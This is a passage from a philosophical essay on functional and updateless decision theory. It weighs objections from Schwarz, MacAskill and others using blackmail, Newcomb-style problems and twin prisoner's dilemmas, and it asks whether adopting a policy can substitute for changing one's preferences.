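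FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, chooses one output for the observation the agent has made, while UDT chooses a policy, which gives an output for every possible observation. In footnotes, they say that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, and that the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms. One sees the number 1 and the other sees the number 2, and they win a prize only if one presses button A and the other presses button B. If each copy considers only its own number, the two buttons may look equally good, and both copies may break the tie by pressing A. An agent that chooses a policy can pick "A if I see 1, B if I see 2" and win.

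The theories may also differ over what "if" means. MacDermott and colleagues think Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but say UDT's notion of dependence seems to match FDT's. They find the theories hard to compare because neither has a formal definition.

### Acting as one would have committed to act

Yudkowsky and Soares summarize FDT by saying that its followers always act as they would have committed to act. A causal or evidential agent that knew in advance about the transparent boxes would bind itself to take one box if it saw the million. An FDT agent takes one box without binding itself, because it treats its present decision as the decision the predictor modelled. A UDT agent follows the idea more literally, by acting on the policy that is best according to its prior, which is the policy it would have bound itself to before it saw anything.

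Under both theories, it doesn't matter whether the agent ever had a chance to commit. This protects it from the researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's virus story, who had already copied the trading program's source code. An FDT program treats the copy as running the same calculation it does, so it refuses to pay, and a researcher who studies the copy can predict the refusal.

MacDermott and colleagues split this behaviour into two parts. They draw graphs in which the agent's decision rule, meaning its way of turning observations into acts, is a separate variable from the act itself. The predictor's forecast depends on the rule. In this framework, an FDT agent chooses the rule d with the highest value of

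E(U | do(Rule = d))

and leaves the observation out of the calculation. They call this feature updatelessness. The other part is a logical notion of cause, on which a change to the agent's rule also changes every other system that runs the same code. Each part can occur without the other.

| Theory | Opaque boxes | Transparent boxes | Against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
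| EDT | One | Both | Cooperate |
| FDT with updating | One | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One | One | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One | One | Cooperate |
| FDT | One | One | Cooperate |

Updatelessness is enough for the transparent boxes, even if the agent considers only the physical effects of its rule, because the predictor studied that rule before she filled them. But it doesn't secure cooperation between twins. An updateless causal agent would still defect, because binding itself to cooperate has no physical effect on a twin in another room.

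Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the value of information. With transparent boxes, an evidential agent expects $11,000. If a blindfold turned the problem back into the opaque version, the agent would expect $990,000, so it should pay up to $979,000 to avoid learning something true and relevant. An FDT agent has no reason to pay for a blindfold, because it chooses the same way whether or not it can see into the boxes.

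### When blackmail is worth paying

Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer makes perfect predictions, and against her the best policy is to refuse. Real blackmailers make mistakes. Suppose she demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage as before, but is right only with probability r, whether the target is a payer or a refuser. A payer gets a letter with probability r and loses $1,000. A refuser gets one only when she errs, with probability 1 − r, and loses $1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy if

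(1 − r) × $1,000,000 < r × $1,000

which holds if r is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

| How often she is right | Average cost of a policy of paying | Average cost of a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990 | $10,000 |
| 99.9% | $999 | $1,000 |
| 99.99% | $999.90 | $100 |

At 99% accuracy, then, FDT and UDT agents pay. They would refuse to pay a blackmailer who was right 99.99% of the time, even after receiving her letter and with the program running.

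Whether the agent should refuse depends on how much less often the blackmailer targets refusers than payers. If a payer gets a letter with probability s and a refuser with probability e, refusing is better when e/s is less than the demand divided by the damage, which here is one in a thousand. If the blackmailer writes to everybody, e/s is 1, so the agent should pay whenever the demand is smaller than the damage.

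Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the costs for a blackmailer who always targets payers and mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. They say the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, which gives $1,100.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

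An FDT agent compares taking one box with taking two by supposing first that its calculation outputs "one box", and then that it outputs "two boxes". But a calculation has only one result for a given input, so one of these suppositions must be mathematically false, like "6288 + 1048 = 3159".

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) raises three problems with this. Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. His first worry is that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, which is how proofs by contradiction work. If FDT's answer is really "one box", then the false assumption that it is "two boxes" implies that box B is empty, but also that it is full and that it contains a round square.

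The second worry is that supposing a falsehood can make an agent's probabilities break the ordinary rules of probability. The agent still has to be certain of basic arithmetic, but arithmetic may entail that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce to justify maximising expected utility, and Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes the agent's probabilities follow those rules.

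Finally, the supposition covers every FDT agent that ever faces the problem, not just one event at one time, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain what should stay fixed. For example, they don't explain whether FDT's answer to a slightly different problem would stay the same if its answer to this one were different.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They have no method for discovering subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They reply that people already reason this way. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. An agent also needs much less than a general theory, since it only has to know how the forecast would vary with its own output. The comparison with mathematicians is less convincing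 when the agent already knows what it will choose, because someone who has proved a conjecture no longer treats its denial as an open possibility.

They add that causal agents also imagine impossible things, and do worse as a result. In their version of an old story, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death predicts people perfectly and will be in whichever city the man chooses. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000. An FDT agent stays and saves the $1,000. A causal agent holds Death's location fixed while it varies its own, so it wants to flee whenever it expects to stay and to stay whenever it expects to flee. If somebody offers it, for $1, a coin that even Death can't predict, it declines, even though letting the coin decide would give it a 50% chance of survival. It calculates that one of the two cities already offers at least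 as good a chance. This is a serious objection to CDT, but it leaves open how an FDT agent should reason about false mathematics.

A better reply avoids supposing false mathematics where possible. Schwarz himself asks why the agent couldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is an ordinary statement that might have been true. MacDermott and colleagues' graphs allow something close to this. When a predictor has studied the agent, her forecast is a physical effect of the agent's decision rule. An updateless causal agent can therefore ask what would happen if it had a different rule, and it will take only one transparent box and refuse a sufficiently accurate blackmailer. Demski likewise notes that UDT needs no impossible suppositions in a game with one player, chance events and a fixed tree of possible moves. The agent picks the strategy that is best from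 the start of the game, even if it doesn't look best from every later point.

This reply doesn't cover twins or copies made earlier, because changing one agent's rule has no physical effect on another's. FDT needs its logical notion of cause for these cases, and MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would learn the effects of such causes. They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute. An agent using it considers what having a certain rule would be evidence of, so it can cooperate with a twin without supposing anything impossible. They expect updateless EDT to differ from FDT only in doubtful cases such as the smoking lesion.

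Schwarz gives an example in which using the logical notion of cause leaves an agent worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He values existing, even miserably, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. If he were instead an updateless agent that counted only physical effects, he would reason that his rule had no influence on his father, and he would stay childless and be happier.

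### Which systems compute the same function?

MacAskill questions whether subjunctive dependence is a fact about the world. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it prints a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means what it means to us, the machine computes the negative of each answer. If people in that country use it to mark positive numbers, the machine does the same sums as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which it is doing. If so, whether a predictor's model computes the agent's function is also a matter of interpretation, and FDT's advice depends on that interpretation. Under a looser standard for what counts as the same computation, some mapping might match part of the US economy to the agent's decision process, and the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

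Differences of notation are fairly easy to deal with, since anyone who knows the convention about minus signs can read one calculator's answer from the other's. The agent needs a translation that somebody can write down and test, and that shows how the forecast varies with its choice. A mapping to the economy is useless for making the decision if nobody could construct it without already knowing what both the agent and the economy would do.

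If the agent isn't sure that a translation holds, it can assign a probability to it. Suppose it thinks the contents of box B match its choice perfectly with probability w and are otherwise unrelated to it. Taking one box is then better by w × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so the agent should take one box if w is above 0.1%. This makes the right choice depend on the agent's own judgement about what depends on what. Demski accepts something similar and suggests treating these judgements as subjective, as many statisticians treat probabilities, though he agrees that more indeterminacy is a drawback.

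MacAskill also objects that most predictors don't model the agent's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, for example, a predictor could do better than chance by going on nationality alone. FDT seems to treat this as a mere correlation and to recommend taking both boxes, although the theory was attractive because taking one box is appealing.

MacDermott and colleagues use an experiment to explain why the two kinds of predictor differ. To measure the effects of a decision rule, one would assign rules at random to many agents and record what happens to them. If the predictor studies how people reason, agents with a one-boxing rule will find more full boxes. If she looks only at passports, a Scot with a two-boxing rule will find the million as often as any other Scot, and will leave with an extra $1,000. Demski accepts that the agent should sometimes take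 both boxes against such weak predictors. MacAskill replies that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. His objection is fair if he finds the evidential argument convincing. It is weaker if the reason for taking one box is that the agent would have wanted to commit to it, because committing would not change the agent's passport.

The line between a predictor and a mere correlation can also be blurry. MacAskill describes a series of cases in which a physical process slowly becomes more like an agent making predictions. At some point, a tiny change would switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski answers that every expected utility theory has such switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change in either value can reverse the choice.

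Dependence is harder to define between systems that are similar but not identical. An agent's brother may reason much as the agent does, but it is unclear whether he would have chosen differently if the agent had. A critic can fairly say that this question has no answer until someone defines the degree to which one function depends on another. Correlation is not an adequate definition. Suppose a gene inclines people to take both boxes and the predictor tests for the gene. Taking one box is then evidence that one lacks the gene, and an agent that relied on correlation would take one box for the same reason that an evidential agent gives up smoking. Counting only correlations between algorithms doesn't help either, because the predictor could be a computer program that runs the genetic test.

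The experiment with random rules gives the right result for the gene, because a new rule doesn't change the gene. It doesn't settle the case of the brother, because giving the agent a new rule doesn't affect him. FDT would need a measure of dependence that is stronger than correlation and weaker than identity, and its defenders haven't supplied one.

### Taking a certain loss

The best-known objection to FDT concerns an agent that knows what each of its options will bring. In MacAskill's example, the agent must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if she predicted the agent would take Right, but put no bomb there if she predicted Left. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted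 Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

Under FDT, the agent should take Left. If death by burning is as bad as losing B dollars, a policy of taking Left costs B divided by a trillion trillion on average, while taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Left is the better policy unless B is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his name for the basic requirement that an agent certain of each option's outcome should take the best one.

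Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. A man can escape ruin by paying $1 to an extremely reliable blackmailer, and he is certain that nothing similar will happen to him again. Schwarz thinks the man would be insane to refuse. If ruin would cost him $1,000,000, the earlier formula implies that under FDT he should refuse only when the blackmailer is right more than about 99.9999% of the time. At 99.99% he should pay, because a policy of refusing would cost him $100 on average to save about $1. But Schwarz can assume a blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing.

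Demski compares someone who regrets taking Left to a gambler who made a good bet, at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and lost. He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. The bomb problem specifies the predictor's error rate, which implies that agents who take Left almost never see a bomb. But a gambler bets before he knows the result, whereas the agent sees the bomb before choosing and could still avoid it and lose only $100.

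Another commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the example doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, a real agent who sees a bomb can work out that the predictor has made a mistake. In that case, UDT recommends taking Left if it is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb. This policy avoids the bomb and almost always avoids paying the $100. The conflict arises only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

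In that case the agent can't tell whether it is the real person or the simulation. An agent that cares only about itself might reason that taking Left kills it if it is real and makes no difference to it if it is the simulation, so it should take Right. The commenter notes that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anybody in them as "me". A third commenter replies that even a selfish person would want to commit to taking Left before looking into the boxes.

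The dispute is again about what a decision theory should evaluate. Schwarz observes that among people who are holding the blackmailer's letter, those who follow CDT do far better than those who follow FDT. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they get the letter, which he allows is sensible for an engineer who wants to build a successful agent. MacAskill would evaluate the agent and the act separately, as causal decision theorists do in Newcomb's problem. Demski replies that, according to CDT and EDT, an agent should then adopt FDT for many of its future problems, while according to FDT it should keep FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think that a correct theory of rational choice should recommend its own use, and they claim that FDT does so in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. A causal decision theorist can reject that requirement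 without contradiction, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

They disagree less about what kind of agent blackmailers would leave alone. To deter blackmail, Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and is too proud to pay.

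## When a policy makes a change of preferences unnecessary

Schwarz's proud agent and an FDT agent would both refuse to pay a blackmailer who is reliable enough. The proud agent refuses because it hates paying, and the FDT agent refuses because refusing is the better policy. If blackmailers treat the two alike, the proud agent gains nothing from its pride that it couldn't have gained by adopting a policy of refusing. This suggests a general argument that an agent able to choose its policy never needs to change what it wants.

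### The substitution argument

The argument substitutes a policy for a change of utility function. It has four premises:

1. The agent's payoff depends only on its policy.
2. Others predict that policy accurately.
3. The agent can carry out any policy.
4. The change brings no other benefit.

Let V(π) be the expected utility of following policy π, measured by the agent's original utility function and including the effects of other people's forecasts. Suppose the agent is considering a new utility function that would lead it to follow policy π′. Since only the policy affects its payoff, the change is worth V(π′). But the agent could also follow π′ without changing, and others would predict this and respond in the same way. So π′ is already among the policies open to the unchanged agent. If π* is the best of those policies, then

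V(change) = V(π′) ≤ V(π*)

A change of preferences can do as well as the best policy but no better. In the game where the AGI promises Alice $4, for example, keeping promises is worth $6 to the AGI whether or not it dislikes breaking them. Everitt and colleagues proved something similar for agents that others can't inspect. The substitution argument also covers agents that others can inspect, as long as they care only about what the agent will do.

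The argument doesn't cover the villain with the neuroscanner, because he responds to the utility function itself. Imperfect forecasts are less of a problem, because the proof only requires others to make the same forecasts about a policy whether the agent follows it out of hatred or calculation. It still holds if a blackmailer is wrong equally often about hateful and calculating agents, but fails if she can recognise hatred more reliably than she can follow a calculation.

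The assumption that the agent can carry out any policy is false for causal agents, which pay once the letter arrives. Coming to hate paying helps such an agent because it will then prefer to refuse when the letter arrives.

People may have the same difficulty. In a conversation on the website of MIRI, which supported the development of FDT, Soares allows that some people may lack the willpower to leave $1,000 in a transparent box, just as some people are too weak to follow a correct moral theory. He believes he could leave the money himself by acting as he would have committed to act, and he suggests that evolution gave people an ability to follow through on promises. He adds that even if no human could follow the correct theory, people could still build AI systems that did.

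Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who values getting fit at $1,000,000, which would take a few dozen visits to the gym. She values skipping each visit at $1,000. If she follows causal decision theory, she never goes, because she doesn't think going today will cause her later selves to exercise. If she follows FDT, she notices she will face much the same decision next week and will presumably reach the same answer, so she goes. This works only if her later selves reason as she does now, and a self who is ill or exhausted may be solving a different problem.

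If she came to enjoy exercise, she wouldn't need to rely on this similarity. She would also avoid the discomfort of forcing herself to go, which no policy could remove. Suppose she needs 40 visits, and the total discomfort is equivalent to a $40,000 loss under her original utility function. Learning to enjoy the gym could then be worth up to $40,000 more than the best policy. The argument has to exclude this kind of extra benefit. An agent that wants only paperclips can't gain in this way, because enjoying its work has no value under its original utility function.

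### Commitment without its cost

An agent that can't trust itself to carry out a policy may be able to pay for a commitment. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that FDT makes this payment unnecessary, and finds it odd that a causal agent should have to pay a penalty to give itself fewer options. An FDT agent facing an accurate predictor considers its own decision process to be as visible as a public commitment, so it gets the effect of a commitment without paying for one.

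Topper illustrates this with Parfit's story about the driver in the desert, but reduces her accuracy to 70%. Being left behind costs the agent $1,000,000 and paying in town costs $1,000. A causal agent won't pay once it is in town, so it has a 70% chance of being left behind and expects to lose $700,000. An agent that will pay has a 30% chance of being left behind and expects to lose 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $1,000,000, or $300,700. To get the benefit that an FDT agent gets for free, the causal agent should therefore be willing to spend up to $399,300 on a commitment that the driver can read as well as she reads an FDT agent's intentions.

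| Driver's accuracy | Causal agent expects to lose | FDT agent expects to lose | Value of the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 70% | $700,000 | $300,700 | $399,300 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $10,990 | $979,010 |

A driver whose predictions are only 50% accurate is guessing, so the FDT agent refuses to pay too. Topper says that costless commitment works better the better the other party can predict the agent. It is also costless only to set up, since an agent that refuses blackmail still suffers the threatened damage if a blackmailer wrongly expects it to pay.

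Topper also ran simulations in which agents reproduced in proportion to what they earned. In one, 3,000 agents faced the transparent boxes, with rewards of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. FDT agents quickly took over, and they did so within 200 generations even when the population started with only causal agents and FDT arose by mutation. When he chose the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of the first six runs. If the predictor is too inaccurate or the rewards are too close together, FDT agents also take both boxes, so they have no advantage.

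These results show that one-boxers do well in a world that rewards one-boxing, but not that an agent needs FDT to do well there, because all the causal agents in this simulation wanted only money. A causal agent that hated taking the second box would have earned as much as an FDT agent, provided the predictor could forecast its choice equally well.

### Four agents and a blackmailer

The blackmail case shows how a policy and a change of preferences differ. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage, so an agent will prefer to refuse if it hates paying by more than the equivalent of $999,000. We compare a causal agent and a functional agent, each with either its original preferences or an added hatred of paying worth $1,000,000. As before, a blackmailer whose predictions are right 99% of the time writes to 99% of payers and 1% of refusers. The table gives expected losses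 by the original utility function.

| Agent | Perfect blackmailer | Blackmailer right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, original preferences | Pays, loses $1,000 | Pays, loses $990 |
| Causal, hates paying | Refuses, loses $0 | Refuses, loses $10,000 |
| Functional, original preferences | Refuses, loses $0 | Pays, loses $990 |
| Functional, hates paying | Refuses, loses $0 | Refuses, loses $10,000 |

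Against the perfect blackmailer, only the causal agent with its original preferences loses anything. The functional agent gains nothing by coming to hate paying, because it would refuse anyway.

Against the less accurate blackmailer, the functional agent with its original preferences pays, because her accuracy is below the roughly 99.9% above which refusing is the better policy. The agents that hate paying refuse and lose about ten times as much on average. Even the functional agent makes this mistake once it has the new preference. By its new utility function, a policy of paying costs 0.99 × $1,001,000, or $990,990, and a policy of refusing costs only $10,000, so it refuses.

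The hatred goes wrong because it produces the same response in circumstances that call for different ones. Once a letter has arrived, a causal agent ignores how accurate the blackmailer usually is and compares only the payment, including any penalty, with the damage. Changing the size of the penalty therefore can't get the agent to refuse accurate blackmailers and pay inaccurate ones who make the same demand and threat.

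A functional agent considers both the blackmailer's accuracy and the size of the demand. If the blackmailer who is right 99% of the time asked for $100,000, then on average a policy of paying would cost $99,000 and a policy of refusing would still cost $10,000. The agent would therefore refuse, although it would pay the same blackmailer $1,000.

A causal agent may still gain by coming to hate paying if most of the blackmailers it meets are very accurate. Suppose a fraction m of them are always right and the rest are right 99% of the time. The agent's expected loss per blackmailer is 1,000m + 990(1 − m) dollars with its original preferences and 10,000(1 − m) dollars if it hates paying, so the change is better if m is above about 90%. If a functional agent can tell which kind of blackmailer it is facing, it does at least as well as the causal agent with either set of preferences, whatever m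 is.

The causal agent could do equally well with a more selective preference, such as hating to pay a blackmailer only when the blackmailer is accurate enough to make refusal the better policy. But to design this preference, the agent would have to work out the best policy for every combination of accuracy, demand and damage. The preference would then serve to make the agent follow a policy it had already calculated.

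### Pride and concern for others

Schwarz proposes changed preferences partly in answer to a question about evolution. Situations like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma have probably been common in human history, so one might expect evolution to have favoured people who make the choices that CDT calls irrational. Schwarz replies that the same behaviour could have come from changes in what people care about. He recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and a chapter of Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for fuller versions of this account.

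In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman is arrested with her clone. If both stay silent, each spends one year in prison. If both confess, each spends five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other spends ten years in prison. A selfish causal agent confesses. But suppose each woman cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. If her clone stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If her clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is never worse and may be better, so both stay silent.

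The amount of concern matters. If each woman gave the other's sentence only half the weight of her own, she would still confess when she expected the other to, because silence would count as ten years for her and confessing as seven and a half.

Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal agent that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise. The proposal is reasonable because people do have pride and sympathy, and CDT is better understood than FDT's logical notion of cause.

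However, concern for others can make an agent easier to exploit. In one of Topper's simulations, agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 10 and the other gets 1. An agent that gave equal weight to both players' payoffs would always cooperate, because cooperating adds 3 to the total whatever the other player does. The population starts with equal numbers of agents that always cooperate, agents that always defect and FDT agents. Each player gets a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time, and FDT agents cooperate only if the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents earn 6.8 on average, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1.

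Concern for others also weakens the effect of pride. In the blackmail case, refusing costs the agent and the blackmailer $1,000,000 each, while paying transfers $1,000 from the agent to the blackmailer. An agent that cared equally about the blackmailer would count refusal as a loss of $2,000,000 and payment as no loss. It would need more than $2,000,000 worth of pride to refuse, about twice as much as a selfish agent. A designer could make the agent care only about people who treat it well, but this would complicate its preferences, as the selective hatred of paying did.

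A defender of FDT can also object that Schwarz has changed the problem. The question was what someone who cares only about her own prison sentence should do, and he describes someone who cares about something else. This objection counts against Schwarz's proposal as an answer to that question, but less so as advice to a designer, who can choose the agent's preferences as well as its decision theory.

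### How to measure success

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers would get on average if they faced a problem repeatedly. On this measure, an FDT agent gets credit for the blackmail letters it never receives. In the comments on his critique, Schwarz says he would rather compare how well agents do across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how they came about. On that measure, an agent that has received the letter gets no credit for having been an unlikely target.

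But Schwarz's measure also counts against his proud agent. If that agent receives a letter, it refuses and loses $1,000,000, just as an FDT agent does. Refusing is the better choice only by its new utility function, which counts the injury to its pride. By its original function, pride is worth having only because it prevents letters from arriving. The case for building a proud agent therefore depends, like the case for FDT, on counting the losses avoided when no letter arrives.

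Yudkowsky and Soares also say that everyone, including causal decision theorists, should be glad if a beloved daughter follows FDT, because people who follow it get more of what they want. A causal decision theorist could accept this and still think that she acts irrationally when she refuses to pay a blackmailer. He might be equally glad to hear that she was too proud to pay.

Average success also depends on which problems an agent faces, and it is easy to invent problems that reward a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards agents for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. They exclude such cases by limiting their claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist won't consider Newcomb's problem fair, because the payoff also depends on what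 is in box B, which the agent can't control.

Schwarz's later post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* adds a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 only if a demon has worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. Those who would also have taken both in the original problem leave with $1,001,000, and those who would have taken one leave with $1,000. Schwarz considers this no less fair than the original, since the demon rewards a disposition in each case.

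By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, Newcomb's Revenge is unfair because the reward depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. The agent can get the million in the original problem by being predictably willing to take one box there, but nothing it might do in Newcomb's Revenge would fill the box. This difference doesn't show that one-boxers do better overall. Suppose the demon is always right, and an agent expects to face the original problem with probability n and Newcomb's Revenge with probability v. Being a one-boxer in the original gains it $999,000 there and costs it $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge, so one-boxing is the better policy if n is more than about 1.001 times v. A UDT agent can make this comparison using its prior, and it will become a two-boxer if it thinks Newcomb's Revenge is more likely.

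Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no precise definition of fairness. They describe a game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. Payoffs depend only on what players do, yet the FDT agent always loses, while a causal agent might win. They think the right comparison is with a game that punishes acting like a copy of the causal agent, but they know of no general way to construct such counterpart games.

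One reader commented under Schwarz's post that people often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character, which makes problems like Newcomb's common, whereas demons who punish trustworthy people are rare. An anonymous reader asked in reply whether the case for FDT depends on an oversimplified view of what people want, since real people also care about integrity, their reputation and doing the right thing. The two comments are compatible, because if people judge character as often as the first reader says, trustworthy agents will do well whether they are trustworthy because of their decision theory or because of their preferences.

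### Can behaviour reveal the design?

Someone who saw an agent refuse a perfect blackmailer couldn't tell whether it followed FDT or was a causal agent that hated paying. Other situations would distinguish the simplest versions of the two designs.

| Test | FDT agent with selfish preferences | Causal agent with changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer right 99% of the time demands $1,000 | Pays | Refuses if it hates paying |
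| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a stranger whose choice is independent | Defects | Cooperates if it cares enough about strangers |

Whether an agent buys commitments is less informative. Before a blackmailer who predicts perfectly makes her forecast, a selfish agent that follows causal decision theory would pay for a device that forced it to refuse her demand. An FDT agent and an agent that hates paying blackmailers would both turn down the device, because they already expect to refuse.

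These tests work because the changed preferences are simple. A causal agent with more complicated preferences could act just like an FDT agent in all of them. For any policy, some utility function assigns 1 to following it and 0 to anything else. If the policy is the one FDT recommends, a causal agent with this utility function will pay the inaccurate blackmailer, take one box and defect against the stranger, because it values these actions for their own sake.

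No amount of observed behaviour can therefore rule out every causal design, but an observer could still prefer the simpler explanation. If an agent takes one box for a million dollars, takes both when the predictor is only guessing, and adjusts to blackmailers in the same way, then a desire for money combined with FDT explains this more simply than a list of special desires. If it refuses every blackmailer no matter what it loses by refusing, hatred of blackmailers is the simpler explanation. Reading the code could help if it stores the agent's goals separately from its decision rule.

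### When one twin changes

An FDT agent may also lose an advantage by changing its preferences. In Yudkowsky and Soares's prisoner's dilemma, twins who follow FDT get $1,000,000 each because they compute the same function. If one twin's preferences change, the two may no longer compute the same function.

Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the smoking lesion shows how FDT represents agents that differ in this way. An agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000, and an agent without it values smoking at −$1. The agent can't tell which utility function it has. The model includes a separate decision calculation for each utility function, and the lesion determines which calculation controls the agent's act.

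Suppose the agent has the lesion. When it considers smoking, it imagines a different output for the calculation that uses its own utility function and leaves the other calculation alone. Let p be its probability of having the lesion, and q the probability that the other calculation would lead to smoking. Since people with the lesion have a 1% chance of avoiding cancer and people without it have a 99% chance, the options are worth:

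- Smoke: p × $11,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Smoking is better by p × $1,000. The agent gains nothing from what it would have done with the other utility function, even though both calculations use the same decision rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't apply this model to twins, but it suggests what would happen if only one of them changed. Suppose one twin comes to care about the other's payoff as much as her own. Cooperating gives her the better total whatever the other twin does, so she cooperates. The unchanged twin knows this, and her own calculation no longer determines what her sister does. She therefore defects and gets $1,001,000, while the changed twin gets nothing. By the changed twin's original utility function, the change has cost her $1,000,000.

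If both twins made the change, both would cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. FDT agents would gain nothing by this, because they would have cooperated anyway. Selfish causal twins would gain $999,000 each, because they would otherwise have defected and got $1,000. The causal twins also don't risk losing any benefit from shared reasoning, since they never treated their choices as linked.

A smaller change might do no harm. If one twin comes to prefer tea to coffee, the inputs to her calculation change, but the part that deals with the dilemma could stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to allow for this in their example of ten FDT agents. Voting costs each agent $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if all ten vote. They say each agent will vote because she knows the others will reason as she does, but they don't require the ten to share every preference.

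Topper accounts for partial similarity with the probability that the other player makes the same choice. In his prisoner's dilemma, if this probability is 80%, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1, or 5.8, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10, or 5.2. Cooperating is better as long as the probability is above 75%. A twin could therefore change its preferences and still do better by cooperating if the twins' choices remained 80% likely to match, but not if the change reduced this to 70%. This calculation requires the measure of dependence that FDT still lacks.

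### Acquiring a disposition and acting on it

Before anyone proposed FDT, philosophers were debating whether an agent could gain by changing how it chooses without changing what it wants. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared two kinds of agent that can have the same utility function. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever best serves its preferences at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return, even if it could gain by cheating them.

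In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarises Gauthier's main argument as follows. It is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it gives an agent the best results it can practically get in its dealings with others, and once the agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it towards others who have it too. Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles this proposal, and Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier among those who explored similar ideas.

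The first step depends on how well agents can read each other. Gauthier did not assume perfect transparency. He called agents translucent if others could detect their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. His condition for the constrained disposition to pay is easy to work out with Topper's payoffs. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a constrained maximiser wrongly trusts a straightforward one, who then exploits it. In all other meetings both players defect and get 4. The average payoffs are:

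- Constrained maximiser: 4 + 3rp − 3(1 − r)q
- Straightforward maximiser: 4 + 6rq

Let r be the share of the population that is constrained, p the chance that constrained agents recognise each other, and q the chance that they fall for a cheat. The constrained disposition is better if p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. If only a tenth is constrained, p must be more than eleven times q.

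Critics have doubted whether an agent could acquire such a disposition. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) describes this as the part of Gauthier's programme that has met the most scepticism, and points out that he doesn't specify how agents would come to constrain themselves. An FDT agent doesn't need to acquire the disposition if a designer builds the rule into it from the start.

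Timing is also a problem if the agent acquires the disposition only for its effects on other people. In the MIRI conversation, Soares says that all causal agents should agree to commit to acting like FDT agents, but only in problems that begin in the future. An agent that chose Gauthier's disposition for causal reasons would be limited in the same way, so the researcher with the old source code could still exploit it.

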